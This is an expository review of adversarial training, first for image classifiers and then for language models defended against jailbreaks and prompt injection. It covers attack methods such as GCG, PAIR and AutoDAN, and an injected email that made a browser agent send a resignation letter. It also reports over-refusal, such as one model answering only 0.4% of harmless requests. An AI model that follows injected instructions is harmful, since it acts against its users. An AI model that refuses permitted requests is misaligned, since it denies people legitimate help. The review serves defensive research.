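Robustness conflicts with ordinary accuracy only when the attacker can reverse useful features within the budget. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example, a number line on which the correct label switches after every interval of length ε. A classifier with perfect ordinary accuracy has a robust accuracy of zero, while one that always gives the same answer gets 50% with or without an attack. But the attacker in this example can change the correct label, which threat models for images are supposed to rule out.

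If the permitted changes never alter the correct answer, an accurate and robust classifier exists by definition. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that common image datasets meet this condition, because images from different classes are further apart than twice the usual budget. The boxes of permitted changes around them therefore don't overlap, and a classifier could label every point in each box correctly. Training on a limited number of images may still not find such a classifier.

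Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that limited data can create a conflict between robustness and accuracy even when a perfect solution exists. In a small example, the correct output is a weighted sum of three input values, with true weights (1, 0, 1). Among the weights that fit its examples, the learner picks those with the lowest sum of squares.

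1. From the single example (0, 0, 1), whose output is 1, it learns the weights (0, 0, 1).
2. Adding the example (1, 1, 0), whose output is also 1, changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5, 1).

Training on the new example, which is correctly labelled, halves the error in the first weight but introduces an error of 0.5 in the second, which was correct before. If the squared first input averages 1 and the squared second input averages 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. With enough varied examples, the data would determine all three weights and the problem would disappear.

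On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy shrank as the labelled training set grew. By contrast, Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only as they added more. Theoretical work from 2020 by Min and colleagues allows for both patterns. Against a weak attacker, the loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero, but it never disappears against an attacker strong enough to change the correct answer.

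Raghunathan and colleagues proposed robust self-training as a remedy. It adds photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier to the training data and trains on every image both with and without alterations. They proved that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, this method makes the predictor robust without increasing its ordinary error. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8.

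| Training | Extra unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images also help ordinary training, so the 91.8% should be compared with the 96.4% that ordinary training reaches with them. The accuracy lost in exchange for robustness therefore fell from 7.9 points to 4.6.

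Under some threat models, adversarial training did not lower clean accuracy. When the attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its size, training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%.

### What the weight in TRADES controls

TRADES makes the balance between accuracy and robustness adjustable. Zhang and colleagues began by splitting the robust error into two parts:

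robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary. In the usual form of TRADES, which Teymourian and colleagues also give, the objective has one term for each:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β × max over δ in S of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) ]

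Here f(x) is the set of probabilities the network gives to the classes, and β is the weight. The program lowers the usual loss on the original image. It also uses PGD to find the permitted change to the image that changes the output most, and penalises the difference between the two outputs. PGD has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the difference and its gradient are both zero at the original. The penalty doesn't involve the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

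This is ordinary training when β = 0, while a very large β makes it best to give every image the same output. Zhang and colleagues tried values in between when training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1.0 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

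On a WideResNet, a weight of 1 gave 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy against PGD-20, while a weight of 6 gave 84.92% and 56.61%. The higher weight increased the natural error by 3.7 points but reduced the boundary error by 11.2, so accuracy against PGD-20 rose by 7.5 points. An ordinarily trained network of the same design had a clean accuracy of 95.29%, which is 6.65 points higher than with a weight of 1.

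*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) cites a finding by Gowal and colleagues that plain adversarial training can reach a balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness comparable to that of TRADES if the training budget is adjusted. The benefit of TRADES may also be overestimated, because *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites experiments in which it masked gradients under certain combinations of weight, batch size and learning rate.

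### The cost across 186 models

In VanillaBench, Bunzel matched 184 of the 186 robust models on RobustBench with published results for ordinary networks. For 90 of them, the ordinary network had the same design. For the other 94, he used a related design, such as a WideResNet-40-8 in place of a WideResNet-70-16. The table shows the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and norm | All matches | Exact matches only | Against the best ordinary model |
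|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum | −7.6 | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum | −17.5 | −14.0 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, maximum | −8.5 | −8.5 | −17.9 |

The exact matches are the best evidence of how much robust training reduces ordinary accuracy, but there are only nine for CIFAR-10 under the Euclidean norm and ten for CIFAR-100. The last column also reflects differences in network design and training data. Only two robust models have higher ordinary accuracy than their matched ordinary network, each by about 0.4 points.

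These averages include old models. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, partly because the networks themselves improved. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.9 percentage points below the best ordinary model.

Bunzel did not train the ordinary networks himself, so differences in training settings affect the comparison. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models for the maximum norm also used extra data. If their matched ordinary networks did not, adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy by more than the table shows.

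### Recent attempts to reduce or explain the cost

Some methods try to limit the loss of clean accuracy by weakening the attack where it adds little robustness. Friendly adversarial training, for example, stops the attack early. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied CIFAR-10 training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with only a tenth of the usual budget. Reducing or removing the perturbations of these images during training had almost no effect on the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the remaining images badly damaged robustness.

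The method therefore gives images near the boundary a smaller fixed perturbation. GAIRAT does the reverse, giving extra weight to the images that PGD can most easily change. The method also encourages the network's output to change gradually between altered versions of an image, instead of staying fixed until the label flips.

The starting point of training can also matter. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) introduces ARAFT, a method for making existing networks robust. These networks identify where a photograph was taken by finding the closest match in a database, and their accuracy is the share of photographs whose top match is correct. For two networks, the table shows the best accuracy under attack that each method reached while losing no more than a given amount of clean accuracy.

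| Method and permitted loss | SuperVLAD | BoQ |
|---|---|---|
| ARAFT, 5 points | 47.3% | 55.3% |
| Plain adversarial training, 5 points | 0% | 0% |
| Plain adversarial training, 10 points | 21.7% | 28.7% |
| Plain adversarial training, no limit | 56.1% | 58.3% |

Plain adversarial training eventually became more robust than ARAFT, but only after losing at least 13 points of clean accuracy. The better method therefore depends on how much accuracy a user can give up.

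Recent theory supports both sides of the older debate. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer trained adversarially can lose a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that training on more examples whose class signal is smaller than the attacker's budget raises clean accuracy on similar test examples but lowers robust accuracy. The attacker can reverse a signal that small, as with the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' problem, so relying on it more makes the attack more damaging.

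*A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) examines whether raising clean accuracy creates new weaknesses. Adding extra pixels with fixed values to CIFAR-10 images raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%. It also made the loss extremely steep along the added pixels, which left the network easier to attack. Resetting those pixels to their fixed values undid most of the damage, so this weakness came from the way the accuracy was gained.

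Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, reached a more hopeful result for classifiers that can take any shape. Under certain conditions on the data, the boundary of the best robust classifier is within a constant times √ε of the boundary of the best ordinary one, where ε is the training budget. If the ordinary boundary is smooth, the limit is a constant times ε. Reducing the budget to a quarter therefore halves the general limit and quarters the limit for smooth boundaries.

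This fits Nakkiran's earlier argument that accuracy suffers because the classifiers are too simple. But the result concerns the distance between boundaries, and even a small shift in a boundary can affect many images if they lie close to it. The version for limited data also requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input values, which is far more than anyone could collect for photographs.

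### Adversarial examples that improve ordinary performance

Adversarial examples can also raise ordinary accuracy when robustness is not the main goal. Cihang Xie and colleagues showed this for ImageNet in 2019 with AdvProp, which trains on both original and altered images. Mixing the two can cause a problem in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each signal using its average across the batch. If a signal averages 0 on original images and 2 on altered ones, an evenly mixed batch would be centred using an average of 1, which is wrong for both kinds of image.

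AdvProp uses separate normalisation layers for altered and ordinary images and shares all other weights. After training, users discard the layers for altered images. AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading network at the time, by 0.7 percentage points. Larger networks benefited more than smaller ones.

In language models, researchers can apply small adversarial changes to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The altered embeddings usually match no real word, so they are useful for training but are not realistic attacks. When Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow used this method in 2016 to train a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the error rate fell from about 7.4% to 6.2%. Random changes of the same size reduced it only to 7.2%, so most of the benefit came from the direction of the changes. A later method, FreeLB, raised BERT-base's average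 score on GLUE, a set of language tests, from 78.3 to 79.4. The much stronger RoBERTa-large gained only 0.3 points.

Robust networks can also be better starting points for other tasks. In 2020, Salman and colleagues retrained ImageNet networks on smaller image collections. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on ImageNet but often did better on the new task, possibly because robust training discourages reliance on weak patterns peculiar to ImageNet. Tsipras and colleagues found that the features of robust networks correspond more closely to the parts of an image that people notice.

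In all three cases, ordinary examples still shape the final model. AdvProp keeps separate layers for them, the language methods keep the changes small, and transfer learning retrains the network on unaltered images from the new task. None requires the final model to withstand a strong attack. The altered examples mainly discourage the network from fitting accidental details, which is most useful when a model is large relative to its training data. This is consistent with Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when training images were scarce.

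### Larger and smaller budgets

Robustness from training at one budget extends only partly to other budgets. Hou and Liu trained a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each of several budgets and tested every network at all of them with PGD-20 attacks.

| Training budget | No attack | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
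| 1 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Training with a budget of 1 lowered clean accuracy by only 2 points. The network was still 51% accurate against attacks with a budget of 4, but it did badly against attacks with a budget of 8. Training with a budget of 8 protected the network at every smaller budget, but that network was less accurate against the weakest attacks than networks trained for them.

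Hou and Liu also trained a single new network on examples made with all of these budgets. The network takes the budget as an extra input and adjusts its internal signals accordingly. On the same tests, it scored 93.85% without an attack and 45.16% at a budget of 8. However, the two figures appear to come from different settings of the network, and a defender rarely knows the attacker's budget in advance. On Tiny-ImageNet with a WideResNet, the method scored 21.82% at a budget of 8, much worse than the 39.61% scored by a network trained only for that budget.

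### Other norms

Training that protects a model under one norm may leave it poorly protected under another. On CIFAR-10, for example, an ℓ₁ budget of 10 and the usual maximum-norm budget each permit changes that the other forbids. The ℓ₁ budget limits the total size of all changes to an image, so an attacker can change ten colour values from 0 to 1. Maximum-norm training never includes such a change, because no value may move by more than about 0.03. It does include images in which all 3,072 values move by about 0.03, a total of about 96, which is far over the ℓ₁ budget.

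Talluri tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, all trained to resist maximum-norm attacks, against several other kinds of attack. Accuracy averaged over the attack types was 12.3 points lower than under maximum-norm attacks alone, and accuracy under the most damaging type, consistently ℓ₁, was 23.5 points lower. The gap between the average and the worst case was therefore 11.2 points, although the paper's abstract gives it as 23.5. These figures depend on the budget chosen for each norm, and there is no natural way to decide which budgets are equivalent.

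An earlier benchmark, MultiRobustBench, tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. According to Talluri, the models did worse than random guessing against whichever attack was most damaging, even where their average robustness had improved.

Training on several norms closes part of the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* describes a version of PGD that tries a step under each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way correctly classified about 47% of images under all of the maximum-norm, Euclidean and ℓ₁ attacks in the test, compared with about 41% for earlier methods. The test came before AutoAttack was in general use, so the true figure may be lower. Hou and Liu point out that a network trained on several kinds of attack is usually less robust against each kind than one trained on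 that kind alone.

### Noise, blur and new sources of images

In 2019, Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training makes networks more accurate under natural disturbances that mainly affect fine detail, such as random noise and blur, but less accurate when the broad structure of an image changes, as with fog or reduced contrast. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail depends more on large-scale patterns, so its accuracy falls when those change.

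AdvProp reduced EfficientNet-B7's average error on a standard set of corrupted ImageNet pictures by 6.5 points, on a scale that measures each network's error relative to an older network's. The set covers noise, blur, weather and digital faults, and error could still have risen on some kinds of corruption even though the average fell.

Images from a new source are a harder test, because they can differ in subject, viewpoint and style as well as quality. In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often carried over little or not at all to newly collected photographs. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main approach that helped, though not consistently.

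## Training language models against attackers that adapt

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers respond with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past the refusals. In a related attack, prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. These prompts are adversarial examples, but the attacker isn't limited to small changes and may write almost any text. Developers train against them with the same loop used for images, but search for the adversarial examples differently.

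### Why PGD does not work directly on text

A language model takes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers. PGD can calculate how to change those numbers, but a small step almost never produces exactly the embedding of another token, so the result is not text that anyone could type.

Searching over real tokens is slow because there are so many combinations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses gradients to choose candidate replacement tokens, then runs the model on many of them to see which work best. R2D2, a 2024 training method by Mazeika and colleagues, used GCG to make its adversarial examples. Each example took 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes.

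### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, dropped the requirement that the altered input be real text. Their attack adds a change δᵢ to the embedding of each token i, with a Euclidean length of at most ε. It repeats this step ten times:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(ŷ | x + δ))

Here x is a harmful request, ŷ is a harmful answer to it, and p is the probability the model gives to that answer. The attack therefore targets one particular wrong output, whereas PGD on images usually only raises the loss on the correct label. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model.

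Their main method, CAT, then updates the weights to do three things:

- make a fixed refusal more likely under the attack;
- make the harmful answer less likely under the attack;
- keep the model good at ordinary conversations, using a separate set of harmless examples.

Without the harmless examples, the model could do well by refusing everything. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks failed similarly, by assigning every digit to one class.

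A variant called CAPO needs no harmless examples because it limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour. It divides the model's odds of giving the refusal over the harmful answer, under attack, by the original model's odds without an attack. Training aims to bring the logarithm of this ratio to 1/(2β) and penalises going further. With β = 0.25 the target is 2, which means odds about 7.4 times the original. A smaller β gives a more robust but less useful model.

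R2D2 needed 299 times as many forward and backward passes as CAPO over a whole training run. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with either new method.

### Does this protect against real text?

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models against three attacks that produce real text and that they had not used in training. These were GCG, AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt. PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against a model trained with R2D2 and on 10% against a similar model trained with CAT. The small model Phi-3-mini resisted all three attacks every time after CAPO training. But PAIR still succeeded often against two of the models trained with CAT. Each test used only 40 harmful requests.

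In a control experiment, the same fine-tuning without the attacks gave no extra robustness. The researchers also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only about four models.

Later work has tried to explain why the protection carries over. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a simplified transformer that learns a task from examples in its prompt. The training attack changes the embeddings of those examples, while the test attack changes the last few examples themselves, to represent text added to the end of a prompt. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related result that training on added text of one length can protect against attacks whose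 length grows with the square of that length. The same paper describes MixAT, which adds some real-text attacks to embedding training and takes about as long as CAT.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found a fault in how researchers had tested R2D2. Safety tests used the chat format for prompts, while many tests of usefulness did not. In chat format, the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests phrased as commands, as the harmful requests in its training data were. It answered both harmless and harmful requests when they were phrased politely, because it had partly learned to recognise a style of writing. CAT and CAPO models refused far fewer harmless requests but had some of the same weakness.

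### Perturbing the hidden states

Latent adversarial training makes the change deeper in the network, in the signals passing between its layers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective as

min over θ of max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ),

where f is the part of the network before the change, g is the rest, y is a harmless answer and ỹ a harmful one. The attack raises the loss on the harmless answer and lowers it on the harmful one, and the weight update does the reverse. That paper's version applies changes at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24, limits their Euclidean length to 6, and finds them with 16 PGD steps. Training takes 500 rounds.

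A change to the hidden states may not correspond to any prompt, so the model may train against attacks that no user could make. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method of this kind, LLM-LAT, on two models. It almost eliminated harmful answers, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% for Qwen2.5 7B.

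*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) trains the model against attacks that, unlike some earlier ones, do not force it toward a harmful answer. The paper reports better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals of requests that merely sound dangerous.

### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

Another approach trains a second language model to write attacks as real text. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), companies commonly run such an attacker against a model, collect the prompts that succeed, and train the model to resist them. The attacker learns by reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through its choice of tokens, as in text GANs that use the discriminator's score as a reward. Like a GAN's generator, the attacker carries what it has learned from one request to the next.

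Running this in two separate stages leaves each side training against an opponent that doesn't respond. Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, trains both sides at once, with one language model playing both roles under different instructions:

1. The program picks a seed request. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, and half are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
2. The attacker reasons privately and rewrites the request. It tries to disguise a harmful request, or to make a harmless one look suspicious.
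3. The defender reads the rewritten request, reasons privately and answers.
4. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
5. The program turns these decisions into rewards and updates the shared weights for both roles.

The rewards have one part for harmful answers and one for appropriate refusals. The table shows the totals if each part is worth one point.

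| Rewritten request | Defender's response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer, no refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Refusing everything is a poor strategy for the defender. The attacker is also rewarded for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Without that reward, the attacker could change the subject instead of finding a better disguise. The program normalises rewards separately for each role, which Liu and colleagues found critical for training one model on opposite goals.

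### What the equilibrium guarantees

Liu and colleagues proved that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero and that a negative score means an unsafe response. The defender can then guarantee a score of at least zero by refusing everything, so its score at equilibrium can't be negative. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could gain by sending that prompt every time, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

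Like the proof that an ideal GAN matches its data, this guarantee describes an end point that training may never reach. It also depends on the judge, since a harmful answer that the judge scores as safe doesn't count as a failure. The rewards used in training differ from those in the guarantee's proof. If the two parts of the training reward have equal weight, a harmful answer to a request labelled harmless scores zero, the same as a refusal.

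### A fixed set of attacks or a learning attacker

To test the effect of the learning attacker, Liu and colleagues trained another defender by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. They also trained versions of each defender with extra examples of ordinary conversation. In the table of results for Qwen2.5 14B, the first three columns of figures show how often harmful requests from three test collections succeeded, and the last shows how often the model answered harmless requests written to look suspicious.

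| Training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 16.9% | 21.7% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% |
| Learning attacker | 27.2% | 5.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Fixed attacks, with conversation | 50.5% | 12.2% | 10.4% | 98.8% |
| Learning attacker, with conversation | 37.2% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 96.9% |

The learning attacker clearly helped on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but on DAN its advantage disappeared once conversation training was added. The most robust defender had no conversation training, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 36.9 to 21.0. With that training, the score was 38.1.

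The defender trained on fixed attacks soon resisted nearly all of them but did worse on new ones. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had a more severe form of the same problem. The comparison doesn't include a trained attacker that stopped learning partway through, so it can't separate the benefit of continual updates from the benefit of using attacks written by a model.

Liu and colleagues also tried automated attacks that adapt their prompts to the model under test. None of these had been part of training.

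| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After | Qwen2.5 14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 30.5% | 18.5% | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 55.5% | 33.6% | 17.0% | 10.5% |
| X-Teaming | 88.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% | 66.0% |

X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of conversation, while Self-RedTeam's attacker gets only one turn. The small improvement suggests that the training protects less well against a form of attack it didn't include.

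The defender could also have merely learned to score well with the judge used in training, which would have inflated the results. But the tests with automated attacks used different judges and still showed improvement, and training with another judge gave similar results.

### Keeping the attacks varied

An attacker can earn high rewards by repeating one tactic that works, much as a GAN's generator can collapse to producing only a few images. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When the defender also learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

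Training the defender may not be enough to keep the attacks varied. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) notes that attack patterns tend to converge during training, and adds a penalty for repetition. It also trains the judge, on the grounds that a fixed judge becomes unreliable as the attacker and defender change. *PIPETTE* describes other methods whose penalties reward differences in wording, so an attacker could satisfy them by rephrasing the same idea.

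Other methods from 2026 draw on past rounds. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) stores cases where the attacker or defender did badly and trains on them again. *CoER* (2026), which defends against prompt injection, trains each side against both current and earlier opponents. It first trains the attacker on examples of successful attacks, because an attacker that never succeeds gets no useful reward. Later, it uses saved attackers to find the defender's remaining weaknesses. Ma and colleagues similarly kept old answers in a discriminator's training data.

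Researchers disagree about whether one model should play both attacker and defender. *MAGIC* (2026) uses separate models because the opposing goals can pull shared weights in conflicting directions. Self-RedTeam handles the same conflict with separate normalisation, which takes less compute than training separate models. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, who also train the two sides together in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), say this is difficult because several properties of both models have to improve at once.

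### OpenAI's automated attackers

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attacker that OpenAI built to test its browser agent, which reads web pages and acts on a user's behalf. The attacker proposes a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the instruction several times before submitting a final version, and reinforcement learning rewards the versions that work. OpenAI then trains the agent on new attacks, prioritizing those that currently succeed.

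In one demonstration, an email in the user's inbox led the agent to send a resignation letter instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI released a newly trained agent in response to such attacks, but the post doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before or after. The post describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker, a model also called GPT-Red. OpenAI trained it alongside a varied group of defenders, using as much computation as some of the company's largest post-training runs. GPT-Red earned a reward when a defender failed, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. OpenAI then used the trained GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6.

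OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios outside its training, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. An earlier version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

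The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from the attacker that supplied the training examples. The test scenarios were new, but GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 learned to resist it. Training a new attacker against the finished model would be a harder test. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does this, using reinforcement learning to build a separate attacker for each defended model.

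On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI also says its tests showed no loss of ordinary abilities and no increase in unnecessary refusals, though it gives no refusal rates.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. The company rechecked jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. In a separate safety overview, it says the model handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones.

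### Reports from Google and Anthropic

Google fine-tuned Gemini in 2025 on examples of instructions hidden in data, then tested Gemini 2.5 with attacks that adapted to the model. Google says it keeps searching for new attacks on Gemini in Workspace, its office software, using human testers and internal and external programmes, and that it updates several layers of defence.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, show how much an attack's success depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Attacks in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

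A low attack success rate per attempt may give little protection against a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

Later Claude models did better on some of these tests. Adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's system card. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan.

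Refusals did not always improve with robustness. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. On cybersecurity-related coding requests, it refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

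These figures are for finished models, which differ in much more than their adversarial training. Developers also use other protections. OpenAI, for example, combines trained refusals with separate classifiers and monitoring for misuse. In 2025, researchers attacked 12 published defences with stronger adaptive methods and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

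### The theorem behind NIST's advice

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. According to the announcement, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, which supports continually monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any sufficiently powerful and consistent set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

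Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a policy that blocks certain prompts and a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The theorem is that, for any such checker, some true statement related to the blocked prompts has no proof the checker will accept. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose a large number n, and consider statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".
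2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. With infinitely many blocked prompts, the statement must be true for some of them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify one of these true statements. A program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
4. That program has to contain the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed amount of other code. If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction.

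For example, if n is a million, writing it down takes about 20 bits. If the rest of the code takes 100,000 bits, the whole program is about a tenth of the minimum length given in the statement.

The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that print a prompt the policy already blocks. Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof doesn't establish this. The theorem also applies to a system that refuses every prompt, and such a system can't be jailbroken. Practical experience still gives good reason to expect that useful models will always have some weakness.

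The main version assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length, but the argument for it is less secure. A program that contains a prompt can output it, so n can't be much larger than the longest prompt. The search program includes the checker, so a checker with a large enough table of answers would make the search program longer than n, and the contradiction would disappear. Such a table would be far too large to build, but the theorem is supposed to cover every checker.

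Vassilev counts safety training as a guardrail, so he intends the theorem to cover models trained against adaptive attackers. But the theorem doesn't establish how often attacks will succeed, how hard they are to find or whether another round of training will help. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct an attack, and he advises defenders to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating their systems. NIST adds that organisations should limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. Training against a learning attacker is one way to pursue that aim, and the evidence that it works comes from experiments such as those by OpenAI and by Liu and colleagues.
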